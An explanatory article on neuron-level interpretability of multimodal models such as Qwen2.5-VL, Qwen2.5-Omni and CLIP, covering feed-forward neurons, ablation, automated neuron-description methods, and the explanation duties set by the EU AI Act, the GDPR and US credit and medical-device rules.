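# Neuron-level explanations of multimodal AI models where transparency is required

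## What is a neuron in a multimodal model, and what does it mean to explain one?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in more than one kind of input, such as images, sound and text. Neuron-level explanation is a family of methods that explain such a model's outputs in terms of its neurons, its smallest working parts. It belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Each neuron is a number inside the network that rises and falls with the input. Researchers record which inputs make the number large, work out how it affects the rest of the computation, and switch the neuron off to see what the model can no longer do. Engineers choose a network's size and training data, but training determines what each neuron does, so nobody knows in advance what any one of them is for. Accurate explanations of this kind would be very useful in medicine,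 credit and policing, where people can demand reasons for a decision.

### From a photo or a recording to a text answer

Suppose someone gives a model a photo of a face, or a four-second recording of a voice, and asks what the person feels. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-VL for images and Qwen2.5-Omni for images and sound, illustrate how a model processes such a request. They are no longer the company's newest, but Alibaba has published their dimensions.

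The photo goes first to an encoder, the part of the model that turns an image or a sound into vectors (lists of numbers). According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), the model resizes the photo so that each side is a multiple of 28 pixels, cuts it into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, and computes a vector of 1,280 numbers for each square. An adapter, a small two-layer network, then combines the vectors of every four neighbouring squares into one vector of 3,584 numbers, the size that the language model in the 7-billion-parameter version uses. A photo of 448 by 448 pixels yields 1,024 squares, which the adapter reduces to 256 vectors.

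Multimodal models process sound in a similar way. Qwen2.5-Omni converts the recording into a mel-spectrogram, a chart of the energy in 128 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. Its audio encoder, which started out as the encoder of the speech recogniser Whisper, turns the chart into vectors that each cover roughly 40 milliseconds (*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report*, 2025), so four seconds of speech become about 100 vectors. These vectors also need an adapter. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026), the report on a comparable model, describes one with two layers that bring them to the language model's width.

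The remaining component is the language-model backbone, which generates text from the encoder's vectors and the text of the question. It is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that Qwen2.5-VL places the image vectors in the sequence beside the word vectors and treats them like additional tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each of the backbone's 28 layers has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the sequence, and a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their results to a running vector at each position, known as the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the running vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks one (the first might be "Angry"), appends it to the sequence and repeats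 the process.

Later models keep the same basic design but vary the details. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes an encoder that also sends image vectors from several of its layers directly into several layers of the backbone. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) gives an audio rate of 6.25 vectors per second, so each vector covers 160 milliseconds of speech.

CLIP, an older OpenAI model that is still widely used, scores how well an image and a text match. It has one encoder for images and one for text, but no backbone that generates text. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) classifies such models as non-generative. To get an emotion from CLIP, a user has to supply candidate descriptions ("a photo of an angry person", "a photo of a happy person") and take the one with the highest score. CLIP's neurons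 are in its two encoders, so an explanation based on them accounts for a score rather than a generated sentence.

### The feed-forward neuron

In this literature, "neuron" usually means only a hidden unit in a feed-forward block. In the 7-billion-parameter backbone, each layer's block takes the running vector of 3,584 numbers, expands it to 18,944 hidden values, one per neuron, and compresses those back to 3,584. A neuron's activation is its value on a given input at a given position.

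*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard picture of a neuron. Each neuron has a stored vector, the key, and the model takes the dot product of the key and the running vector to measure how well they match. A simple non-linear function, which in the paper's model replaces negative results with zero, turns the match into the neuron's activation. The activation then scales a second stored vector, which the paper calls the value. "Write vector" is a clearer name, because the neuron adds the scaled vector to the running vector. Both stored vectors stay fixed after training, and only the activation changes from input to input. The output of the feed-forward block is the sum of all its write vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

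Most current language models use a more elaborate version called SwiGLU, which Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested along with several relatives. It lowered prediction error; Shazeer had no theory of why, and credited "divine benevolence". *Prox* (2026) still lists it as the most widely adopted gated design, with Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral as examples. In a SwiGLU layer two stored vectors share the work of the key, a gate vector *g* and an input vector *u*. For neuron *i* and running vector *x*, with *w* as the write vector:

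activation: aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

output of the block: a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

The dot is the inner product (the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries). The function Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

A toy layer with three neurons and a running vector of two numbers shows the arithmetic. Let x = (2, 1), and let the first number count towards the answer "angry" and the second towards "calm". (A real model also rescales x before this step.)

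| Neuron | g | u | g · x | u · x | Activation | w | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.76 | (1, 0) | (1.76, 0) |
| B | (−1, −1) | (1, 0) | −3 | 2 | −0.28 | (0, 2) | (0, −0.57) |
| C | (1, 1) | (0, −1) | 3 | −1 | −2.86 | (0, 1) | (0, −2.86) |

The contributions add up to (1.76, −3.43), which moves the running vector from (2, 1) to (3.76, −2.43). "Angry" was slightly ahead before the layer and is far ahead after it. Neuron C contributed the most. Its write vector points towards "calm", but its activation was negative, so the layer subtracted that vector. Setting C to zero gives (3.76, 0.43), which still leaves "angry" well ahead, so the largest contributor to the answer was not necessary for it.

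Negative activations also occur outside the toy example. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can strongly add its write vector in one context and strongly subtract it in another. They also compared gate and input vectors in 12 language models, including Qwen2.5-7B, and found the two nearly perpendicular in the large majority of neurons. A single neuron therefore usually applies two separate checks to the running vector, so describing it as one key for one pattern is a little too simple for current models.

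*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the hidden width. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL backbone, that gives 28 × 18,944 = 530,432 neurons. *Reviser* (2026) gives the same two dimensions for the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, so making the language model multimodal added no neurons to the backbone. Each neuron has three vectors of 3,584 weights, and the neurons together account for about 5.7 billion of the model's parameters. Every position in the sequence uses the same neurons but has its own activations, so the photo's 256 vectors alone produce about 136 million activations.

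The image encoder has another 110,592 neurons by the same rule. *Property Neurons in Self-Supervised Speech Transformers* (2024) applies the key-value view to networks that process only speech. Counting is less straightforward in mixture-of-experts models, which have many alternative feed-forward blocks per layer and run only a few for each token. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes the text-generating part of Qwen3-Omni as a mixture-of-experts model.

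### Three things people mean by explaining a neuron

Explaining a neuron can mean finding what activates it, what its output adds to the model's computation, or whether the model's behaviour depends on it. These are separate findings, and each takes a different experiment.

To learn what activates a neuron, researchers run a collection of inputs, the probing dataset, through the model and examine those that activate the neuron most. The neuron's description is a phrase or sentence that sums up what those inputs have in common. Geva and colleagues did this by hand for 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer text model. For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing examined the 25 text openings with the highest activations and noted every pattern that occurred in at least three. All 160 neurons had at least one pattern. Some patterns were shallow, such as text ending in "substitutes",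 and others were topical, such as television shows. The topical ones were more common in the upper layers.

Researchers can work out which words a neuron promotes without running any input, by multiplying its fixed write vector by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into token scores. Geva and colleagues checked how often the top-ranked word was also the word that came next in the neuron's strongest activating text. This almost never happened in the lower ten layers, but the rate climbed to 3.5% in the upper layers. That is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, so there is a real connection, but even in the upper layers the words didn't match for more than 96% of neurons. The test is strict because it compares a single word with a single text. It may not be valid for the lower layers, because it assumes that every layer represents words as the last layer does, an assumption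 Geva and colleagues call naive.

Testing whether a model's behaviour depends on a neuron requires an intervention. Deactivation, also called ablation, sets chosen neurons to zero or another fixed value. Steering raises or shifts their activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. An attribution score, which estimates how much a neuron contributed to one output, is a substitute that takes less computation. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) deactivated neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni that were specific to emotions both in recorded voices and in written descriptions. Setting 1,618 of them to zero, about 0.3% of the backbone's total, reduced accuracy at naming a speaker's emotion by more than a tenth. Accuracy at recognising animal sounds, speaker gender and spoken language did not fall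 that far until the number reached 71,812. This is good evidence that emotion recognition relies on the group, but it does not show which individual neurons matter.

The answers can differ for the same neuron. Gerstner and Schütze examined one in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open text model, using a sample of 20 million tokens. Its strong positive activations often fall on punctuation, at points where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead". A description based on those texts would mention pauses and contrasts, but would have no reason to mention "again", the word that the neuron's write vector points away from. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron may suppress "again" where a similar word belongs. On the word "once", where "again" would be a natural continuation, the activation is weakly negative, so the neuron promotes "again" instead. They left ablation to future work,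 so it is not yet known whether OLMo's output depends on this neuron. They also chose their cases for being easy to interpret, and a typical neuron is likely to be harder.

A multimodal neuron responds to the same concept in more than one modality, for instance to an angry voice and to the written sentence "The speaker feels angry".

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so no single short description fits it. Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which suggests that this problem may be common. Because of it, some researchers study the units of a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large set.

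### Heat maps and the model's own account

Neurons are only one level at which to explain a model. *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models* (Dang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also lists tokens, embeddings, layers and whole architectures, and treats methods that work on the input separately. The best known of these input methods produce heat maps, also called saliency maps. One common technique alters parts of an image, records how much the prediction changes, and colours the parts that mattered most. For the voice recording, such a map might highlight a stretch in the third second, but it would not show whether the model responded to the pitch, the loudness or a swear word. Neuron-level explanation is about these intermediate steps between input and prediction. Because a neuron has a separate activation at every position, a researcher can combine the two approaches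 and find where in the clip an "angry voice" neuron was active.

A user can also ask the model why it answered "Angry", and it may reply that the voice was loud and sharp. The model generates this explanation the same way it generated the answer, one token at a time, and nothing in that process requires the explanation to describe the activations that led to "Angry". The explanation may be right, but checking it requires evidence from inside the model.

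Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Descriptions of neurons must be shown to be faithful too, because a person or another model writes them after studying a small number of inputs, and they may not fit other inputs.

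## What must be explained, and to whom, where transparency is required?

Hospitals, banks and police forces that use an AI model may be legally required to explain its results. In the European Union, this duty comes mainly from the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed the use of personal data since 2018. The United States has a much older rule about credit refusals and a recent set of principles for medical devices. The rules differ a lot in who receives the explanation and how much it must contain.

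Suppose a software company builds a voice-analysis tool on a model such as Qwen2.5-Omni and sells it under its own name. An insurer runs the tool on claims calls and rejects one caller's claim partly because the tool rated her voice as nervous. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, the software company is the provider because it developed the system and put its name on it. The insurer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The caller is an affected person, the Act's term for someone subject to the resulting decision.

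### When emotion recognition is illegal, and when people must be told

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data means personal data that technical processing extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A tool that infers emotions from a recorded voice or a photo of a face fits the definition, but one that reads only a typed complaint probably doesn't, even if the same model runs both and the same neurons respond to anger in both. Because the definition depends on purpose, a general model that can name emotions becomes an emotion recognition system when a provider offers it for that use. Laboratory studies of emotion neurons fall outside the Act because it exempts systems that exist only for scientific research.

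Emotion recognition at work and in education has been illegal since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists it among the practices that Article 5 prohibits, except for medical and safety uses. The insurer therefore couldn't use its tool to monitor the mood of its own call handlers, however well it explained the results. The national market surveillance authorities that police the Act gained their powers only on 2 August 2026, and most member states were not on track to set them up by then, according to Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog.

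In other settings emotion recognition is legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, so the duties described below apply. Article 50(3) also requires deployers to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Reed Smith (2026) confirms. The Act exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, so a suspect in a police interview may never be told about the analysis. The insurer must tell its callers, but a recorded message would probably be enough. Article 50(3) doesn't entitle them to know what the tool concluded or why.

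### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 governs what the software company has to tell the insurer. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions for use, which have to cover, among other things:

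- the system's intended purpose, and the accuracy the deployer can expect
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce the accuracy or create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where appropriate, how well the system performs on particular groups of people
- where applicable, what the system can do to provide information relevant to explaining its output
- where applicable, information that helps the deployer interpret the output
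- the human oversight measures, including technical ones that make outputs easier to interpret

Most of this concerns behaviour that a provider can measure from outside. In the instructions for the voice tool, the provider might state that it returns a score between 0 and 1, that it is right on 70% of test calls, that it does worse on bad phone lines and with older speakers, and that nobody should act on a score below 0.6. An insurer could then use the score sensibly without knowing how the tool computes it.

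The explanation item requires providers to describe any explanatory functions the system has, but because of the words "where applicable", it probably does not require them to build one. The general duty in the article's first paragraph is stronger, but it depends on what the deployer needs to use the output properly. That might be very little for a narrow tool with a well-understood error rate, but a doctor using a model that produces a page of findings from a chest scan may need much more, including at least some indication of which parts of the scan led to which finding.

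Providers can't yet look up how much they must explain. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges that the technical standards for high-risk systems are late. The amended AI Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13. Once the standards are out, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply, so the standards may matter more in practice than the wording of Article 13.

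### What the deployer must tell the affected person

Article 86 is the part of the Act closest to what most people would call a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies only if a deployer has based a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. The decision must also have legal effects on the person or affect her to a similarly significant degree, and she must consider that it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements.

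Annex III includes credit scoring, recruitment, education, law enforcement, migration and, under biometrics, emotion recognition. Article 86 covers every entry except critical infrastructure, but it doesn't apply where EU or national law makes exceptions, which could matter a good deal in policing. The Act also exempts listed systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an analysis from a Dutch research programme, warns that operators could use this exemption to avoid classing their systems as high-risk. This is less of a concern for the voice tool, because a listed system that profiles people can't use the exemption.

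Article 86 requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision and the main elements of that decision. The insurer could meet this requirement by telling the caller that the tool rated her voice as nervous, that a claims handler saw the rating together with her documents, and that the handler refused the claim because of a missing receipt and the rating. This doesn't explain why the tool rated her as nervous, and Article 86 doesn't clearly require the insurer to find out.

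The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) reads the right to explanation more broadly. In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it argues that an explanation has to let people recognise a possible breach of their rights, because otherwise they could not use their right to complain to a market surveillance authority. On that view, the insurer should disclose the system's purpose, the data it used, how it used them and how it reached the outcome. BEUC is a lobby group arguing for what it would like official guidelines to include. Still, its argument has some support in the Act, because under the preamble, which AlgoSoc quotes, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. For example, a caller who suspects that the tool misreads foreign accents can't do much if told only that the tool played a part.

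### How the 2026 delay affects these duties

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but left most of the Act unchanged. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), a German law firm's summary, stresses that the general application date remains 2 August 2026 and that each duty needs checking separately.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
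| Notice of emotion recognition (Article 50(3)) | 2 August 2026 |
| Information from provider to deployer (Article 13), Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Information from provider to deployer (Article 13), systems in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Explanation to the affected person (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 formally, probably 2 December 2027 in practice |

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in Chapter IX and the amending regulation postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rule that makes those systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in the postponed part and doesn't apply to them until 2 December 2027. A caller who wanted an explanation in October 2026 could argue that Article 86 identifies the systems by reference to a list that already exists. The insurer could answer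 that no system on the list is legally high-risk yet. The insurer's argument seems stronger, because it would be odd to enforce a right whose central term has no legal effect, but only a court can settle the question.

The transitional rule for older systems could weaken the right to an explanation for longer. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The Act counts deployers as operators, so on a literal reading, an insurer that kept using the 2026 version of its voice tool might never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. However, SRD Rechtsanwälte describe the provision as limiting "high-risk obligations", and one could argue that a remedy for affected persons isn't one of those. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public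 authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change.

### Medical devices mostly fall outside Article 86

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it falls under Annex III. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU product laws in Annex I, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. Those laws include the medical device regulations, so a model that looks for tumours in scans will usually be high-risk as a medical device. Article 86 applies only to Annex III systems, so a patient whose scan the model misread would have no claim to an explanation under that article, even after August 2028.

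Some devices fall into both groups. A device that infers a patient's emotional state from her voice could be both a medical device and an emotion recognition system under Annex III, and the European Union regulation allows for such overlaps. Article 86 could then apply if someone made a decision about the patient based on the output.

The hospital, as deployer, would still receive the Article 13 information, but the Commission could reduce what that includes. A new provision allows it to limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for products where the sector's own law gives equivalent or better protection, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where those limits apply, so how much transparency the Act will require of medical AI is unsettled as of late 2026.

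### The GDPR right and the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, which already applies, lets people ask the organisation that controls their data whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell them the significance and likely consequences of the processing. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this required explaining the individual decision or only describing the system in general.

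In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on what a company must explain to a person affected by an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet gave a negative result. She asked for the logic behind the check. According to the CJEU press release, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had provided neither meaningful information nor an adequate reason for withholding it. The court responsible for enforcing that decision needed to know what the company had to disclose, so it referred the question to the CJEU.

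The court held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, according to the judgment as quoted by datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection site. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Because it must cover what was "actually" applied, a general brochure about how credit scoring works would not be enough, since it would not tell the woman what had happened in her case.

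The Court also ruled that a complex formula or a description of every step of the computation would not suffice, because neither is concise or intelligible to the person asking. It suggested that telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result could suffice. A statement such as "with two more years at your current address, the check would have been positive" is much easier to understand than a list of weights, and she can dispute it. It is also a claim about the model's behaviour, so anyone with access to the model can test it by changing the input and running the model again.

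Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrets. The Court accepted that they deserve protection but refused to let a company decide the matter alone. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes this as in camera (private) review. The judgment also weakened an Austrian provision that generally excluded access where it would endanger trade secrets. In its commentary *CJEU confirms “right of explanation”*, the law firm Stibbe expects the judgment to significantly affect organisations that make automated decisions about individuals.

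Article 22 limits the GDPR right to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. If a human claims handler actually weighs the voice rating against other evidence, the insurer can argue that the decision was not solely automated. The Court narrowed the scope for this argument in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. AlgoSoc explains that an automated score can itself count as the decision if it plays a determining role in what follows. An insurer whose staff nearly always follow the rating would probably owe the caller an explanation under the GDPR.

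Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it will probably be used mainly for decisions made partly by people and partly by software. AlgoSoc's example is public bodies that use an algorithm to pick out suspected fraud cases for officials to investigate. BEUC argues that courts should interpret "meaningful" the same way in the AI Act and the GDPR. Courts seem likely to do so, since the word and the purpose are the same in both. If they do, the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard will also shape explanations under Article 86. Police work needs separate treatment because a separate directive, not the GDPR, governs the processing of personal data in criminal investigations.

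### Credit refusals and medical devices in the United States

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s, long before lenders used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

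The commentary also describes how a lender that uses a points system can choose the reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed. For example, if applicants who just passed average 30 points for time in their current job, 25 for existing debt and 20 for length of credit history, and a refused applicant has 12, 20 and 19, the gaps are 18, 5 and 1. The notice would list time in her current job first and existing debt second. The method is simple because a points system scores each factor separately and adds the scores. A neural network combines its inputs in ways that are harder to separate, so the lender needs another way to find out which factors lowered the result.

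In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, took the position that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A circular only sets out the agency's reading of the law, and the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. Lenders and applicants therefore do better to rely on the regulation itself, which requires specific reasons and makes no exception for complicated models.

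In June 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices. The principles call for clear communication with the people who use a device or receive care with it, and with administrators and others who depend on it. The information should cover the device's intended use, performance, risks and limitations, and, when available, its "logic", meaning how it reached an output. The phrase "when available" allows for devices that nobody can explain.

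A federal statute gives some developers a stronger incentive to explain their software's recommendations. It exempts certain software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device if those clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. But the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, so a multimodal model that reads scans or heart recordings remains a device however good its explanations are.

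### What an explanation has to provide

These rules specify what people must receive and let companies decide how to produce it. None of them mentions neurons or any other internal part of a model.

| Rule | For whom | About the system or a single decision | How detailed | How checkable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Deployer | The system | Enough to interpret outputs and use them properly | Conformity assessment and market surveillance |
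| AI Act, Article 50(3) | Anyone exposed to emotion recognition | Use of the system | Notice only | The person can see whether she received it |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | Single decision | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Complaint to a market surveillance authority |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person whose data the organisation used | Single decision | Procedure and principles actually applied, in plain terms | Authority or court, which can inspect trade secrets |
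| US Regulation B | Refused credit applicant | Single decision | Specific principal reasons, usually no more than four | Regulator or court can compare the reasons with the factors used |
| US, Canadian and British device principles | Clinicians, patients and others | Mainly the device | Use, performance and limits, with logic when available | No enforcement, because they are voluntary |

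## How is a neuron described in words?

Nearly every method for describing a neuron follows the steps Geva and colleagues used: run a probing dataset through the model, record the neuron's activations, collect the items that activate it most, and look for a phrase that fits them. They did the last step by hand, with 25 texts per neuron. At that rate, describing the whole backbone of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL would require reading more than 13 million texts. Researchers have worked on automating neuron description since about 2017.

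Suppose an image encoder contains a neuron that nobody has described yet. The probing dataset is 400 photos of people and animals, each cut into 100 squares, which gives 40,000 activations. The squares with the highest activations come from photos of a woman laughing, a man shouting at a referee, a child at the dentist and a snarling dog. Someone who saw those squares highlighted would probably describe the neuron as "bared teeth", while someone who saw only the whole photos might write "strong emotions". Most of the methods below therefore record where in the input the neuron was active, as well as how strongly.

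### Matching neurons to labelled pixels

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human describer with a large set of labelled images. The set, called Broden, merges several image collections and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the images are labelled pixel by pixel. They studied convolutional networks, an older design in which each neuron applies the same small filter at every position in the image and so produces a map of activations.

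For each neuron, Bau and colleagues found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions, and counted everything above that level as active. They then enlarged the map to the size of the image and measured how well the active region matched the labelled region for each concept, over the whole dataset:

IoU = (pixels both active and labelled) / (pixels active, labelled or both)

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they do not overlap. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label if its score is above 0.04, a low threshold.

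For N, 0.5% of 40,000 is 200 active squares. The scores might look like this:

| Label | Labelled squares | Labelled and active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 5,000 | 130 | 130 / 5,070 = 0.03 |
| Mouth | 600 | 120 | 120 / 680 = 0.18 |
| Muzzle | 150 | 40 | 40 / 310 = 0.13 |
| Mouth OR muzzle | 750 | 160 | 160 / 790 = 0.20 |

Network Dissection would label N "mouth". That's roughly right, but 480 of the 600 mouth squares did not activate N because the lips were closed. The dataset has no label for teeth, so the method cannot produce a more accurate label.

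Bau and colleagues asked crowd workers whether each label described most of the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly. They included only neurons that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise places, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Early layers respond to simple colours and textures, for which the Broden dataset had too few labels. Sometimes an automatic label matched the right pixels but named the wrong concept, as when the method labelled one neuron "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

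The last row of the table comes from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020), which extends the method by combining labels with AND, OR and NOT to form descriptions such as "cat OR dog". There are far too many possible formulas to try them all, so the paper uses beam search, which extends each of the ten best formulas so far by one concept, scores the results by IoU, and repeats with the new best ten. For the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

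Longer formulas corrected some mistakes. Network Dissection labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula, which included pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields, scored 0.17, so the neuron evidently responds to sports grounds in general. But an accurate formula can still be hard to interpret. Another neuron was labelled "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense only once one sees that the images all contain vertical rails, a concept Broden has no label for. Telling meaningful combinations from unrelated ones required looking at the images. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by eye and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones.

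These searches are also slow. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) includes a beam search that first estimates each new formula's IoU, then stops measuring once the remaining estimates are too low to make the list. This reduces computation but still requires labelled pixels. *CoSy* (2024) notes that compositional explanations apply mainly to convolutional neurons. The feed-forward neurons of a language-model backbone need other methods.

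### From fixed labels to free text

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a system that writes its own phrases. Crowd workers looked at the most active image regions for about 20,000 neurons in seven vision models and wrote down what the regions had in common, with three workers per neuron. The researchers trained a captioning model on the 60,000 answers. For a new neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, marks the active regions, generates 50 candidate descriptions and ranks them by this score:

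score(d) = log p(d | E) − 0.2 × log p(d)

Here *d* is a description and *E* is the set of active regions. The term p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions with *d*, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use *d* regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the second term penalises phrases that fit almost everything.

Suppose the captioning model gives "people" a probability of 0.05 for N and "bared teeth" a probability of 0.02. An ordinary captioner would output "people". But workers use "people" for 2% of all neurons and "bared teeth" for 0.01%. With natural logarithms, "people" scores −3.00 + 0.78 = −2.22 and "bared teeth" scores −3.91 + 1.84 = −2.07, so MILAN outputs "bared teeth".

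On networks not seen in training, MILAN's phrases were closer to human descriptions than Network Dissection's labels. In one test, MILAN's similarity score was 0.38 and Network Dissection's was 0.24. But MILAN described brass instruments as noodle dishes, sometimes fell back on vague phrases such as "similar color patterns", and left out the cupcakes when describing a neuron that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

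*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) did away with both the pixel labels and the human descriptions by using CLIP. A researcher supplies any list of words. CLIP scores how well each word matches every image in the probing dataset, and the method picks the word whose scores rise and fall most nearly as the neuron's activations do. Suppose N's activations on four photos (a grin, a snarl, a closed-mouth smile and a car) are 9, 8, 1 and 0. If "teeth" scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 on the same photos and "smile" scores 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, the cosine similarity with N's activations is 0.99 for "teeth" and 0.68 for "smile". (Cosine similarity compares the pattern of two lists and ignores their overall size.)

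*CLIP-Dissect* reports that compositional explanations are at least 200 times slower than this comparison. The method found labels such as "graduating" and "nursery" for neurons in later layers. It also inherits CLIP's weaknesses, so it will miss a word that fits the neuron well if CLIP can't reliably match that word to images.

Another method, Describe-and-Dissect (2024), uses existing language models to write a detailed description of a neuron from the images that activate it most, whereas MILAN had to train its own generator, according to *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025).

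### Weighted concepts and an agent that runs experiments

The methods described so far look mostly at a neuron's highest activations. Linear explanations, also from 2024, are meant to cover the whole range. They describe a neuron as a weighted sum such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat", where "dog" and "cat" stand for how likely the image is to contain each animal. The formula predicts an activation of 3 for a dog, 2 for a cat and 5 for both. The formula for N might be "8 × snarl + 7 × grin + 1 × closed-mouth smile", which includes the weak response that "bared teeth" leaves out. The concept values come either from the dataset's labels or from SigLIP, a model that matches images and text much as CLIP does.

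MAIA (2024) describes a neuron by running experiments on it. It is an agent, a language model that chooses which tools to use and in what order. It can look at the images that activate a neuron, and it can also generate new images and edit existing ones, so its tests aren't limited to the images in a fixed dataset. Given the laughing woman, MAIA could guess "laughter", edit the photo so that her mouth is closed but her eyes still crease, and find that N's activation drops to almost nothing. It could then generate a snarling wolf, see a high activation, and change its description from "laughter" to "bared teeth".

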